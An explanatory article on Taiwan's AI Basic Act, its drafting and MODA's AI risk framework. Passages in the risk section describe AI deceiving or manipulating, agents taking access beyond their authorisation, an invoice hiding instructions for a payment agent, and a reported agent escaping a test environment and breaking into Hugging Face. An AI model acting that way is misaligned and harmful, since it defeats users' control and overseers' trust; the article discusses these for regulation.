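# Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council and the AI Basic Act

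## The council and its work on AI before the law

Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council (NSTC, 國家科學及技術委員會) is the cabinet-level body that funds academic research, runs the science parks and coordinates science policy across ministries. Since 14 January 2026 it has also been the authority responsible for the AI Basic Act (人工智慧基本法), a 20-article law on how the government should promote and govern artificial intelligence. The council published the first government draft in July 2024. Parliament passed the law on 23 December 2025 and made the council its governing authority (Focus Taiwan, *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare*, 2025). By then the council and its predecessor ministry had worked on AI for about eight years through grants, national plans and guidelines, without a general AI statute.

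### Who does what, and what a basic act is

The premier heads the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, which oversees 31 ministries and other agencies, according to the Taiwan Politics Database. The cabinet drafts bills and the yearly budget and sends them to the Legislative Yuan, the parliament, for debate and a vote. Legislators can also introduce their own bills, and several did so on AI from 2019 onward.

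No single cabinet body has ever been responsible for AI. The NSTC handles research, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA, 數位發展部) handles the digital economy. One of MODA's offices, the Administration for Digital Industries, has a statutory duty to guide and reward innovation in AI. In *淺談當前人工智慧發展的若干重要法律議題及法制展望*, a June 2024 survey of Taiwanese AI law, the lawyer Hsiung (熊) expected that office to play an indispensable part in future AI rules. Most other uses of AI fall to the sector authorities (目的事業主管機關), the ministries and commissions that already regulate each field. For example, the Financial Supervisory Commission approved an industry association's rules on automated investment advice, which took effect in June 2017. The rules require firms to supervise their algorithms and set up internal controls to do so.

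A basic act (基本法) sets principles and duties for the government and leaves detailed rules, and normally penalties, to other laws. An ordinary regulatory statute applies directly to people and companies. The Road Traffic Management and Penalty Act, for example, sets fines for drivers. A basic act declaring support for innovation would not have let companies test self-driving cars on public roads, because the tests would still have broken traffic law. Parliament therefore passed a special statute in late 2018 that lifts liability under the traffic, highway and aviation laws for approved experiments with unmanned vehicles. The authorities had approved nearly 20 such experiments by June 2024.

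Hsiung doubted that an AI basic act would do anything comparable. Taiwanese law did not clearly settle who pays when an autonomous system injures someone. Hsiung asked whether the act would declare principles and policies without any operative rules if legislators saw no urgent need to answer such questions.

### From the National Science Council to the NSTC

The council dates back to 1959, when the government adopted guidelines for the long-term development of science and set up a committee to oversee research, according to an editorial in the Taipei Times (2022). The committee became the National Science Council in 1967, according to NTU Scholars' *National Science and Technology Council*, and then the Ministry of Science and Technology in March 2014. The ministry became the National Science and Technology Council on 27 July 2022.

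The ministry had already held most of the council's powers on paper. Its founding statute, which the Presidential Office published as *科技部組織法* (2014), put it in charge of planning national science policy, reviewing the science budget, supporting research, developing the science parks and managing the national science development fund. But it lacked standing over other ministries, since it was one of them. The 2022 reform merged it with the Board of Science and Technology, the cabinet's science policy office. Kooperation International's *Taiwan*, a German profile of the council, notes that the council has a larger role across ministries than the ministry did.

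The council now does four main things:

- It funds research at universities and institutes, under subsidy rules that the NSTC (2026) last amended on 10 April 2026.
- It reviews the science spending plans of the whole government, including those of ministries that it does not control.
- It coordinates those ministries.
- It runs the Hsinchu, Central and Southern science parks through three bureaus.

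A council meeting on 16 September 2026 gives some idea of what coordination involves. The National Development Council, the cabinet's planning agency, reported there on AI training (Lin, 2026, *投資台灣AI世代，國科會聚焦育才、跨部會拚40萬人次*). The education ministry handles schools and universities, the economic and labour ministries handle training outside them, MODA concentrates on software, and the NSTC helps to train university researchers. They share a target of filling 400,000 training places by 2028. That figure counts enrolments, so one person who takes three courses may count three times.

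This work rests on an older basic act, the Fundamental Science and Technology Act (科學技術基本法) of 20 January 1999. In the version in the national law database, *科學技術基本法* (2017), Article 3 requires the government to keep funding science within its means and to strive for yearly growth in national research spending, up to an unspecified "appropriate" share of GDP. The act also requires the government to hold a national science conference every four years and to draw up a development plan. The council ran the twelfth conference in 2024, and the resulting plan covers 2025 to 2028.

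Yet the same act contains provisions that change what people may lawfully do. Article 6 lets universities and institutes own the results of state-funded research, free of the usual restrictions on state property. According to the government's explanatory note, *科學技術基本法部分條文修正案總說明*, the 2017 amendments were also meant to exempt the income from such research, including shares, from further property rules, and to let academics with administrative posts work part-time for start-ups. Two years later the Ministry of Science and Technology (2019) announced record growth in academic start-ups and credited the revised act. The ministry was assessing its own reform, and start-ups might have multiplied anyway. Still, Hsiung's worry about empty declarations need not hold for every basic act, since much depends on whether the drafters include a clause or two with direct legal effect.

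### The money

On 15 July 2026 the council approved a plan for a record NT$176.8 billion in government science spending in 2027, according to the Central News Agency's *116年度科技預算1768億元創高 強化AI新十大建設* (2026). That is NT$10.3 billion more than in 2026, according to Epoch Times Taiwan's *科技預算創高 明年增至1768億元* (2026). In 2024, 27 ministries and agencies shared NT$151.7 billion. The 2027 plan is about 5% of that year's central government budget, which is more than NT$3.6 trillion according to SETN's *明年度總預算已編列完成！卓榮泰喊話立法院：別把新舊預算擺在一起審* (2026).

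The council reviews all of this money but spends only part of it. Its own budget proposal for 2027, published on 5 November 2026, is NT$89.73 billion, with more for AI computing and space, according to Epoch Times Taiwan's *AI算力、太空布局加碼 國科會預算近900億元* (2026). That is roughly half the total in the July plan, although the two figures come from different stages of the budget and may not cover the same items. A breakdown from 2019 gives a better idea of where the money goes. That year the Ministry of Science and Technology held NT$38.8 billion, or 41% of the regular science budget, according to its *強化支持學術研究策略說明* (2019). About 77% of that was the ministry's own programme spending, 18% went to its affiliated institutes and 5% to the science parks.

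In *振興科技提升研發效益*, slides for a meeting of university presidents in January 2026, the council's present head, Wu Cheng-wen (2026), wrote that research funding had risen for ten years while results had improved only a little. He blamed the habit of judging research by counts of papers, patents and licence fees. He argued that those counts had helped Taiwan catch up with richer countries but were the wrong measure for a country that had nearly caught up.

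### The AI record, 2018 to 2023

The government declared 2017 the first year of its AI era and released the Taiwan AI Action Plan in 2018. The plan ran until 2021 and had five themes: training AI specialists quickly, backing pilot projects, making Taiwan an international hub for AI innovation, opening up regulations and test sites, and bringing AI into industry. The self-driving statute of late 2018 fits the fourth theme. Also in 2018, the Ministry of Science and Technology began funding AI research centres at universities.

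All five themes aim to expand AI. In 2019 the ministry addressed what kind of AI to develop, in its AI research and development guidelines (人工智慧科研發展指引), which rest on three core values. AI research should be human-centred, meaning that it respects dignity, freedom and basic rights. It should serve sustainable development by balancing economic growth against social progress and the environment. It should also be diverse and inclusive, which covers openness to different backgrounds, dialogue between disciplines and public understanding of AI.

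From the values the ministry derived eight principles:

1. common good and well-being
2. fairness and non-discrimination
3. autonomy and control
4. safety
5. personal privacy and data governance
6. transparency and traceability
7. explainability
8. accountability and communication

The list resembles those in other AI ethics codes. Under the guidelines, AI researchers should do their best to observe the principles, but the guidelines do not clearly apply to a bank or hospital that buys a finished system. In October 2023, the Financial Supervisory Commission issued six core principles for AI in finance. They cover many of the same topics (fairness, privacy, safety, transparency, accountability, sustainability) and came with eight supporting policies, including a detailed guide for firms and a review of existing rules.

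The guidelines on generative AI, which the Executive Yuan issued in August 2023 for itself and its agencies, are a good deal more concrete. Generative AI means systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images on request. The guidelines have ten points, and Hsiung quotes the main prohibitions:

- Officials must write confidential documents themselves and may not use generative AI for them.
- They may not give a generative AI system confidential information, personal data or anything that their agency has not agreed to make public, and they may not ask it questions that could touch on confidential business or personal data.
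- Agencies may not fully trust what such a system produces. They may not base an administrative act directly on unconfirmed output, or make that output the sole ground for a public decision.

The one exception is a closed model that runs on an agency's own machines. Once the agency has confirmed that the system is secure, officials may use it according to the document's classification level. The responsible official must always make the final judgement about risk, and AI may not replace that official's independent thinking. Agencies should also disclose their use of generative AI where appropriate.

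Officials can follow these rules directly, which is hard to do with "common good and well-being". However, the rules bind only the executive branch, and Hsiung classes them, like the earlier plans and guidelines, as closer to policy or administrative guidance than to law. If an agency refused a citizen's benefit claim based on a chatbot's answer, the citizen could point to a breach of the rules but would have to seek a remedy under other laws.

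### "AI Island" and the ten projects

The current agenda is called "AI Island", and its main vehicle is a set of ten AI infrastructure projects (AI新十大建設), named after the ten construction projects that industrialised Taiwan in the 1970s. In a talk reported by Wang (2026) in *從半導體強國邁向智慧科技國家 詹方冠解析AI新十大建設推動策略*, Chan Fang-kuan, deputy head of the National Development Council, described the projects and openly acknowledged that they partly repackage existing policy. One group covers applications: smart public services, AI in every trade, and a domestic AI industry. Another covers silicon photonics (moving data between chips by light), quantum technology and robots. The rest supply foundations such as computing power, data, skills and capital. Taiwan had 208.6 petaflops of computing capacity in 2025, the thirteenth most in the world (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). The government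 plans to raise public-sector capacity from 124 to 449 petaflops by 2028. The NSTC's share of the work includes much of the public computing and research training, such as one-month robotics courses for people with master's degrees and doctorates. It oversees the National Applied Research Laboratories, whose high-performance computing centre runs the Taiwania supercomputers.

### Two ministers

Wu Tsung-tsong (吳政忠) led the ministry through the 2022 restructuring and headed the council until May 2024. The generative AI guidelines, the start of a Traditional Chinese language model called TAIDE, and a second AI Action Plan in 2023 all date from his term. The new plan kept the 2018 plan's emphasis on talent, industry and international standing, and added the human and social questions that AI raises.

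His successor, Wu Cheng-wen (吳誠文), is also a minister without portfolio, a cabinet member with no department of his own. In *科研扎根 × 成果落地 共創社會價值* (2025), Wu listed the AI Action Plan among several national programmes, with others for chips, net-zero technology and ageing. By January 2026 his AI priorities focused more on industry. Noting that Taiwan is the world's largest shipper of AI servers, he called for research on whole AI systems, "sovereign AI" (models and computing under domestic control), an industry selling AI systems and services, and a culture of using AI. The difference from his predecessor is one of emphasis, since the 2023 plan already had a theme on technology and industry, and the council published its draft of the AI Basic Act under Wu.

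He has said less about the dangers of AI. On 16 September 2026, during a debate in the American technology world about whether AI threatens human survival, he said that Taiwan must ensure "human autonomy" (人類自主) whether it develops AI or only applies it, according to Epoch Times Taiwan's *降低AI風險 國科會：著重人類自主* (2026). The idea was already part of the council's work. "Autonomy and control" was the third principle of 2019, and the 2023 rule that AI may not replace an official's own thinking applies it to office work. It suits that setting well, because the risk there is that a tired civil servant will approve whatever the machine has written. The American debate concerns systems that people might be unable to correct or switch off. For those systems, a commitment to human autonomy states the goal but not how to achieve it.

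## How the 2024 draft became the 2025 law

Legislators began work on an AI law five years before the government did. In May 2019 Hsu Yu-jen (許毓仁) and 20 colleagues introduced a bill for a basic act on AI development, according to Chang Chung-hsin (2026), in *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護*. The Taiwan People's Party (TPP), a small opposition party, introduced its own AI bill in September 2022, but neither bill became law.

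### The council's draft and the move to MODA

The NSTC began planning a government bill in 2024. It consulted companies, agencies and academics, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading*, and the cabinet brought the ministries together to agree on the wording. On 15 July 2024 the council published a draft, which had 18 articles according to TIPLO's *Taiwan NSTC rolls out draft proposal for Artificial intelligence Basic Act* (2024). The public had 60 days to comment, until 13 September.

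Under the draft, the government would promote and subsidise AI, open up public data, sort AI uses by risk and assess its own use of AI. The lawyers Tseng and Huang compared the draft with Taiwan's other basic acts, such as those on road safety and on science, in *NSTC announced the draft Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*.

The council sent the draft to the Executive Yuan on 22 October 2024. On 26 February 2025 the cabinet handed the bill to MODA and made it responsible for interpreting the provisions later. Chang reports that the cabinet did this because AI touches on national security and managing high-risk AI affects people's rights. MODA was already in charge of AI risk management and data governance. This matches the draft, in which Article 10 already made MODA responsible for the risk framework.

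The council was still studying AI legislation in October 2025, when it sent section chief Wang Kai-ping to an AI conference in Amsterdam, partly to learn how other countries were legislating, as he recounts in *荷蘭 World Summit AI論壇參訪行程* (2025).

The cabinet approved its bill on 28 August 2025 and sent it to parliament. K&L Gates' *New Development* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, calls the bill a slightly revised version of the council's draft and lists a few differences. The cabinet ruled out a new AI agency and left coordination to MODA. It added national security to the interests that AI must not harm and called for rules restricting or banning harmful uses. It also narrowed a research exemption that had drawn heavy criticism in 2024.

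### The rival bills and the vote

Parliament had been holding hearings since April 2025. Legislators submitted as many as 14 alternative versions, according to Chuang and Kuo's *Taiwan's AI Basic Act passed, but poses further questions about AI regulations*. The governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) has a minority in parliament, so the opposition Kuomintang and Taiwan People's Party (TPP) could pass clauses that the cabinet disliked.

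Ko Ju-chun (葛如鈞) of the Kuomintang led the effort, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan passes first AI Basic Law to regulate technology* (2025). His bill, which had 37 signatories, and a bill from Hsu Yu-chen (許宇甄) and 19 others were the source of two of the most disputed parts of the Act, the strategy committee in Article 6 and the preference for new technology in Article 11. Those two bills and four others named the NSTC as the central competent authority.

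Parliament adopted some proposals only in part. The TPP wanted the government to treat large datasets as valuable assets and to reward companies that contributed data to a shared platform. Parliament did not adopt the language on data as an asset, but Chang traces the incentives in Article 10 to the TPP's bill. Wan Mei-ling (萬美玲) and 17 others proposed making intellectual property protection a separate principle, which the Act does not include. They cited a June 2023 letter in which the intellectual property office said that training a model on large numbers of works involves copying them and therefore requires the owners' permission.

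In committee, MODA and the NSTC both advised against some of the opposition's provisions. Opposition legislators deferred the disputed clauses to negotiation in the full chamber, where their majority passed them. DPP members objected to naming the NSTC as the authority because basic acts traditionally name none, but the clause passed with Kuomintang and TPP support on 23 December 2025. Focus Taiwan gives no vote count and reports the DPP's objection to this clause rather than to the whole Act. President Lai Ching-te promulgated the Act on 14 January 2026. Parliament also adopted related resolutions, including a request for impact assessments.

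The vote partly undid the transfer of February 2025. Under the NSTC's draft, sector authorities were to work with the council whenever existing rules left a gap. The cabinet then made MODA responsible for interpretation. Article 18 of the final Act requires sector authorities to consult the central competent authority, which is again the NSTC, but MODA keeps the risk framework. Chuang and Kuo asked which of the two should manage the detailed rules. The Act settles this only in part, because Article 2 leaves every matter within a sector authority's field to that authority.

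### The seven principles

Article 4 lists seven principles that the government must follow when it promotes AI research and use. They largely overlap with the eight in the 2019 research guidelines. K&L Gates' *Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council Has Published the Draft Bill* (2024) traces each of the seven to a foreign or international text.

| Principle | What the government must do | Model for the 2024 draft |
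|---|---|---|
| Sustainable development and well-being | Consider social fairness and the environment; provide education and training that narrow digital divides | Hiroshima Process code of conduct |
| Human autonomy | Support people's autonomy, basic rights and cultural values; allow human oversight; respect the rule of law and democratic values | OECD recommendation on AI |
| Privacy and data governance | Protect personal data and trade secrets; keep data use to a minimum; open non-sensitive data for reuse | US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights |
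| Security and safety | Protect systems against threats and attacks; keep them robust | US Blueprint; Singapore's proposed framework for generative AI |
| Transparency and explainability | Disclose or label AI output appropriately, so that people can judge its risks and its effect on their interests | EU ethics guidelines of 2019 |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Avoid biased algorithms as far as possible; prevent discriminatory results for particular groups | US Blueprint |
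| Accountability | Ensure that those involved take responsibility, both inside their organisations and towards society | Singapore's proposed framework |

The legal scholar Wang Chi-hsuan compared the council's principles with those in a private foundation's draft and found that both differed little from the principles of major countries. He disagreed with both drafts on how to write the principles into law.

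These principles bind the government, so a company that sells an unexplainable credit-scoring system does not break Article 4. The transparency principle would apply to the company only if the financial regulator wrote it into a rule for lenders. The digital rights group Access Now supported the list during the consultation but asked the council, in its *Submission of initial inputs on preview of the draft* (2024), to explain how the principles would apply to anyone outside government. The final wording still addresses only the government.

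### Money, data and work

Article 9 requires the government to budget generously for AI "within its financial means", much as the 1999 science act does for research, but sets no amount. Current plans include the ten AI infrastructure projects approved in 2026, which Premier Cho Jung-tai said would cost more than NT$130 billion over four years, according to SETN. Article 10 allows subsidies, investment and tax breaks for AI industries. It also requires the government to publish results and assessments every year, so parliament and the public can check whether the money is doing any good. Article 11 lets sector authorities set up test environments where companies try out new AI products and services.

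The data provisions aim both to make more data available for AI and to protect privacy, which can conflict. Article 13 requires the government to open, share and reuse data, and to improve the quality and quantity of data for AI. The government must also ensure that training and output reflect Taiwan's cultural diversity and protect intellectual property. Article 14 requires sector authorities to work with the privacy regulator to avoid unnecessary collection of personal data and to promote privacy protection in systems' design and default settings.

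A separate bill on data innovation (促進資料創新利用發展條例) would put the first of these aims into practice. Chang found a problem in its definition of government data, which covers data an agency has "obtained" as well as data it has produced. An agency may hold reports, photographs or theses whose copyright belongs to someone else, and releasing them as open data could give away rights the agency does not own. Chang would require agencies to open only material that the government made with public money.

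Article 15 requires the government to use AI to protect workers' rights, close the skill gaps that AI creates, and help people who lose their jobs to AI find new ones suited to their abilities. The Act provides no unemployment benefit of its own and does not specify how officials should decide whether someone lost a job because of AI or because of a fall in orders.

### What became of the 2024 objections

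The Judicial Reform Foundation, a Taiwanese civil society group, criticized the council's draft most sharply. Although it supported legislation on digital technology, it compared this draft to a train that could accelerate but not brake. Several of its objections no longer apply to the final text, but the record contains no evidence that its submission caused the changes.

The foundation complained, correctly, that the draft named no competent authority, although its Article 17 gave the NSTC a role in interpretation. The final Act names the NSTC as the national authority and city and county governments as the local authorities.

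It also objected that the draft required the government to review its laws but gave agencies no deadline for revising their rules. The basic acts on communications and on the ocean each allowed two years. Article 18 now allows two years as well, which puts the deadline in January 2028, but the Act sets no consequence for missing it.

A third complaint was that under Article 10 of the draft, sector authorities "may" set risk standards, so a ministry could lawfully do nothing. Article 16 of the Act uses "shall" (應), but has them set standards according to the needs of risk management, so a ministry that sees no need in its field still has some room to wait.

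The research exemption changed more. Article 12 of the draft exempted AI research and development from liability rules until the system went into use, as long as the work followed the basic principles. The foundation warned that a company could call its product a trial and escape responsibility. For example, if a hospital tried out a diagnostic system on real patients, the developer could have argued that the system was still in development. Article 17 of the Act, following the cabinet's bill, excludes from the exemption tests in real environments and any use of research results to provide products or services, so the hospital trial would not be exempt. The Act still does not define "research" or "application", which leaves some borderline cases open, such as a developer running a new model alongside doctors without showing them its results.

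The critics got very little on two other points. The foundation wanted rights that people could assert in court, such as a right to withdraw from an automated system or to have a genuine alternative to it. It pointed out that the basic acts on education and on indigenous peoples contain rights. The AI Basic Act mentions basic rights as a goal but grants no new ones. Chang, writing after the law passed, thought this was a worse flaw than the lack of penalties.

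The critics also wanted a list of banned uses. The foundation cited the EU's bans on social scoring and subliminal manipulation, and Access Now named remote biometric identification, automated gender detection and the prediction of behaviour. The Act does not name any banned uses. Article 16 requires the sector authorities to restrict or ban harmful applications "in accordance with laws and regulations", so a ban depends on other legislation. Access Now had also asked for a public register of AI systems, or at least of those that public authorities use. The Act requires agencies to assess the risks of their own AI, but not to publish the results or keep a register.

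The law placed little burden on companies. Legislators had discussed penalties for AI developers and users, but the final Act has none. Tseng and Huang advised readers to watch the sector rules that would follow, and K&L Gates gave its clients similar advice. The foundation argued that such an open-ended law could hurt business too, because companies might hold back while waiting for the rules. That is plausible, and the two-year deadline only partly solves the problem.

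Reactions to the Act after it passed were mixed. *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia*, a Stanford CDDRL commentary, was favourable. Chuang and Kuo stressed that the division of labour between agencies was unsettled. Chang classed the Act as "soft law", closer to the approaches of Japan, Britain and Singapore than to those of the EU and South Korea, whose AI laws carry penalties.

### The strategy committee

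Article 6 requires the premier to convene a National AI Strategy Special Committee of scholars, civil society and industry representatives, ministers, agency heads, mayors and county magistrates. The committee coordinates and supervises AI policy and adopts national AI development guidelines (國家人工智慧發展綱領). It must meet at least once a year and in emergencies. The NSTC does the committee's staff work.

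The cabinet doubted that it needed such a body. In a written report to parliament in May 2025, it argued that existing arrangements between ministries could handle a major or urgent AI event. It also suggested using the meetings on digital policy and law it had set up in April 2023. Three ministers without portfolio led those meetings, with separate groups for AI law, personal data, data innovation and digital services. Critics also feared that a new committee would duplicate this work.

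The cabinet had a point about emergencies, since a group of ministers can meet more quickly than a large committee that includes mayors and professors. But the older meetings helped ministries coordinate, while the committee gives outsiders and local governments a formal role in setting national policy. The law also requires the premier to chair it. Chang expects the committee to take over some of the older body's functions.

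The cabinet announced the committee on 21 May 2026, and it first met on 23 June. According to the Central News Agency, the committee agreed at that meeting on a vision of sovereign AI built on local data and on free and democratic values, and chose education, health care, finance and justice as the areas in which to demonstrate it. Work in finance was already under way. Wang reports that the government is working with 16 institutions to develop a language model for Taiwanese financial rules and credit analysis.

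Cho told the meeting that AI policy had to draw on the cities and counties as well as central government. Two of the most prominent local leaders, Chiang Wan-an of Taipei and Lu Shiow-yen of Taichung, did not attend, according to *卓榮泰主持國家AI戰略委員會首次會議 成員蔣萬安、盧秀燕都缺席* (NOWnews, 2026).

The guidelines were still unwritten. The NSTC is to draft them for the committee's review, according to Chung (2026) in *Executive Yuan announces new AI committee*, and in June Cho asked the members for their ideas. The Act sets no date for the first version. Because the committee needs to meet only once a year, it could legally wait until 2027 to consider a draft. Meanwhile the agencies are working towards January 2028. On 17 September 2026 Su Chen-kang, a deputy head of the NSTC, said the government would take two years from the Act's passage to build its systems for risk management and data governance, according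 to Hsieh (2026) in *AI「降速」聲浪！政院：AI發展與應用仍是全球重要趨勢*. If the guidelines come late, ministries may write many of their rules before they see the national strategy.

### When new technology and other laws conflict

The legislators' other major addition is in Article 11. When the interpretation of the relevant rules clashes with other rules, officials should give priority to promoting new technologies and services, as long as this complies with the principles in Article 4. Under the milder version in the council's 2024 draft, the interpretation of laws should not hinder new technology. Ko's bill went further than the final text and would have had the state amend other laws if necessary.

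Article 11 also requires the government to provide "fair use" (合理使用) for the development and training of AI. In copyright law, the same term means using a work without the owner's permission, so an AI developer might read Article 11 as permission to train on books and news articles without paying for them.

Chang argues that it gives no such permission. The executive can subsidise a developer, but only parliament can write an exception into the Copyright Act, and only a court can decide whether a particular use is fair. A court looks at the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took and the effect on the work's market.

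Chang's second argument is that copyright law prevails over a general policy in favour of AI because it deals specifically with the use of protected works. Under Taiwan's general statute on legislation, the Central Regulation Standard Act (中央法規標準法), a special law on a matter takes precedence over a general one, and no rule places a basic act above special laws.

Chang illustrates the point with university theses. The Degree Conferral Act requires the National Central Library to make theses available to readers on its premises, even if the author objects. In that situation, the Act takes precedence over the author's usual right under copyright law to decide on publication. Chang thinks the library still could not use Article 11 to train a language model on those theses, because overriding the authors' rights in this way would not comply with Article 4.

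The sponsors defended the clause in their explanatory note, arguing that AI research inevitably runs into older laws on matters such as training data and liability, and that the state should support this research within the limits of Article 4. A defender could add that under Article 1 other laws apply to matters this Act does not cover, which suggests that the Act governs the matters it does cover. This is reasonable, but it seems too weak to set aside a specific property right, especially as Article 13 requires the government to protect intellectual property. Article 11 could matter more where a ministry is interpreting its own ambiguous rules and no special law settles the question. In that case, an official could lawfully choose the reading that lets a new service go ahead.

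Chang would prefer the government to help developers pay for licences, using the subsidies in Articles 9 to 11, and to publish standard licensing terms. According to Wang, by June 2026 the government was preparing licensing terms for the text used to train sovereign AI and guidelines on generative AI and copyright.

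## How the law decides what is high-risk

The AI Basic Act reserves some of its most specific duties for "high-risk" AI but does not define the term. Officials have to work out its meaning from Article 5, Articles 16 to 19, and the risk framework that MODA issued on 7 July 2026.

### From Article 5 to Article 19

Article 5 of the Act requires the government to avoid uses of AI that injure people's lives, bodies, freedom or property, or that damage social order, national security or the environment. It must also avoid uses that break existing laws through discrimination, false advertising or misinformation. If a sector authority, after consulting MODA, finds that an AI product or system is a high-risk application, that product or system must carry clear precautions or warnings. MODA and other agencies must provide or recommend evaluation tools to help with these decisions.

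Under Article 16, MODA's risk framework must fit international standards, and the sector authorities follow it when they write their own rules and help industries draft codes of conduct. Under Article 17, the government must settle who is liable for high-risk AI and on what conditions, and must set up a system of remedies, compensation or insurance. The two-year limit in Article 18 applies to these rules too. Article 19 requires government agencies to assess the risks of their own AI, plan how to deal with those risks, and adopt rules for use or internal controls.

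On 21 May 2026 Premier Cho set deadlines for these duties, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to establish national AI strategy committee* (2026). Agencies had to assess their own AI by July and set up internal controls within a year. Ministries have until January 2028 to write rules and industry guidelines for the fields they regulate.

In January, MODA published a handbook on AI for public agencies, with a chapter on risk management. It sent a draft of the risk framework to the cabinet in March, according to its *AI Risk Taxonomy and Assessment Framework*, and the final version took effect on the day it was published. It is hard to tell how many agencies met the July deadline, because they don't have to publish their assessments.

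Parliament requested impact assessments on children, human rights and gender alongside the Act. The human-rights assessment was due within three months of the Act's passage. The Central News Agency reported that MODA had published all three by mid-July and that each ranked deepfakes among its top three risks.

### The framework's four steps

The framework is a manual for sector authorities. *MODA Establishes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Classification Framework* (Tseng and Cheng, 2026) notes that the framework does not directly bind private companies. It covers only civilian AI and leaves military systems to defence law, yet one of its examples of serious harm is a major defence decision system whose algorithm nobody can audit.

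An authority starts by listing the ways its industry uses AI or expects to use it. For each use, it records the purpose, the technology and the people involved, including third parties who never interact with the system. Each entry covers one use, so one language model could appear several times.

The authority then checks each use against 20 types of risk and marks each type as present, absent or not applicable.

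| Group | Types of risk |
|---|---|
| A. Flaws in the system's technical design (8) | A1 security holes and attacks; A2 lack of transparency; A3 departure from human intent and social values; A4 dangerous capabilities; A5 privacy and data protection; A6 intellectual property; A7 discrimination and bias; A8 false or misleading information |
| B. Problems in operation and human use (6) | B1 over-reliance and unsafe use; B2 loss of human autonomy; B3 illegal content; B4 fraud and deepfakes; B5 cyberattacks; B6 agents acting beyond their authority |
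| C. Effects on society and the environment (6) | C1 unbalanced competition between companies and states; C2 concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits; C3 inequality and worse jobs; C4 damage to the value of human creative work; C5 environmental harm; C6 cognitive warfare and threats to information sovereignty |

Three of the entries concern systems that people may fail to control. A3 covers badly set goals, which can lead a system to depart from "the developer's original intent or society's ethical values", with results that are hard to correct. A4 covers abilities such as "deception, manipulation, autonomously acquiring resources or developing new capabilities". Developers may build these abilities in, or the system may develop them itself or learn them from its environment.

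B6 covers AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks by operating other software. An agent may drift from its instructions and "autonomously obtain system access beyond the scope of its authorisation". Agents can also trigger one another in ways that neither developers nor users expected. In the month MODA published the framework, an OpenAI agent left a controlled test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, according to IT Home's *全球金融监管标准制定机构呼吁* (2026).

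For each risk it has marked as present, the authority then decides whether the use could cause serious harm to national security, basic rights, life, property, social order or the environment. It must disregard how far existing laws, administrative measures and technical protections reduce the danger. The use does not need to have harmed anyone already. If the answer is yes for any of the risks, the whole use is high-risk.

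Law.asia's *AI Basic Act* describes the Act as having two categories, high-risk and non-high-risk. In practice, the checklist allows a third answer, "hard to judge yet". An authority that gives this answer must collect data and feedback on the use and decide again at its next review.

In the last step, the authority returns to existing safeguards and judges whether they cover each risk fully, partly, poorly or not at all. It can fill gaps with encouragement, such as industry codes, self-assessment checklists, training and advice for small firms. It can also require labels on AI-generated content, prior approval, outside audits, event logs or a way for people to appeal.

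The framework calls for bans only where a use causes the harms in Article 5 and current technology cannot effectively manage or reduce the risk. Article 16 of the Act does not include the second condition.

### An illustration: a bank's payment agent

Suppose a bank wants to offer small businesses an AI agent that reads their invoices and pays those invoices from their accounts. The sector authority would be Taiwan's financial regulator, the Financial Supervisory Commission, which has not ruled on a case like this.

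The commission would list the agent's purpose, the language model it uses, the data it reads and where it runs. The parties involved are the developer, the bank, the customer and whoever receives the payments.

The agent might pay someone without authority (risk B6). An attacker could hide instructions in an invoice (A1), or a fraudster could imitate a supplier's voice to get a payment approved (B4). A2 also applies if nobody can reconstruct why the agent made a payment. The commission could mark C4, damage to creative work, as not applicable.

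The assessment is then quick because the framework's appendix includes a nearly identical case, an agent that carries out unauthorised financial transactions and causes major losses. The bank may have daily limits, fraud alerts and staff who approve large payments, but the commission has to ignore these safeguards at this stage, so the agent is high-risk.

In the last step, the commission checks whether those limits and approvals would reliably prevent the loss. If so, it need not add anything. If they help only partly, it could require the bank to log every action or have a person approve payments above a certain size. The Financial Stability Board, which sets standards for financial regulators worldwide, similarly recommended in October 2026 that firms specify, according to risk, when an agent must get human approval before continuing, IT Home reported. The board's final guidance also dropped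 its earlier advice to treat AI as a "virtual employee".

The agent remains high-risk however good the bank's controls are, so the commission should require a warning to customers, and the government has to make clear who pays when something goes wrong. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) suggests that present law offers only a starting point. Under the Civil Code, a customer would normally have to prove that someone's intentional or negligent act caused the loss. Under the Consumer Protection Act, a manufacturer is liable for damage from its product unless it can prove that the product met the expected safety standards on release.

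Neither rule easily settles a dispute between the bank, the developer and a customer who gave the agent too much access. A rule under Article 17 could, for example, require the bank to refund the customer first and then claim against the developer.

Until the commission writes such rules, the bank has no obligations under the framework. In *Taiwan's AI Risk Classification Framework*, Tseng expects the framework to affect companies through the regulations and policies that agencies later base on it.

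### Does the test catch too much?

The bank case is harder to classify if the agent can spend at most NT$1,000 a day. If the cap is a technical protection, the commission must ignore it and the agent is still high-risk. But the possible loss is too small to count as serious if the cap is part of the agent itself. The framework requires authorities to judge the objective characteristics of the use, but it does not define how to separate the use from its safeguards. The same doubt arises with an agent that only prepares payments for a clerk to approve.

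On the stricter reading, a great many uses would be high-risk. The appendix counts misleading information that causes investors major losses as serious harm, and almost any popular chatbot could produce such information. It also includes AI training that uses enough electricity to affect national emissions targets. If warnings appear on most AI products, people will probably stop reading them. A bank with careful controls would also get the same label as one with none, so the label would do little to reward careful controls.

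Leaving safeguards out at first still makes sense, because a ministry that counted its own rules could conclude that nothing in its field was high-risk. It would then have no list of where a failure of those rules would do the most harm. Leaving safeguards out also makes it easier to compare a heavily regulated field such as banking with one that has few rules.

The framework also tries to limit the burden by requiring that measures be proportionate and that authorities weigh the opportunities and service quality people would lose if an industry did not adopt AI. For example, a hospital that refuses a useful diagnostic system also puts patients at risk.

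But this weighing happens in the fourth step, after the authority has decided what is high-risk. It could spare the bank a lengthy approval process, but not the warning or the need for liability rules, which follow from the label. The main limit on the label is therefore the word "serious", and the framework attaches no sum of money, number of victims or probability to it. The appendix is only a guide, and authorities must judge case by case, taking account of the vulnerability of disadvantaged groups. Unless ministries agree on thresholds, they may well interpret "serious" differently.

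### What the sector authorities have done

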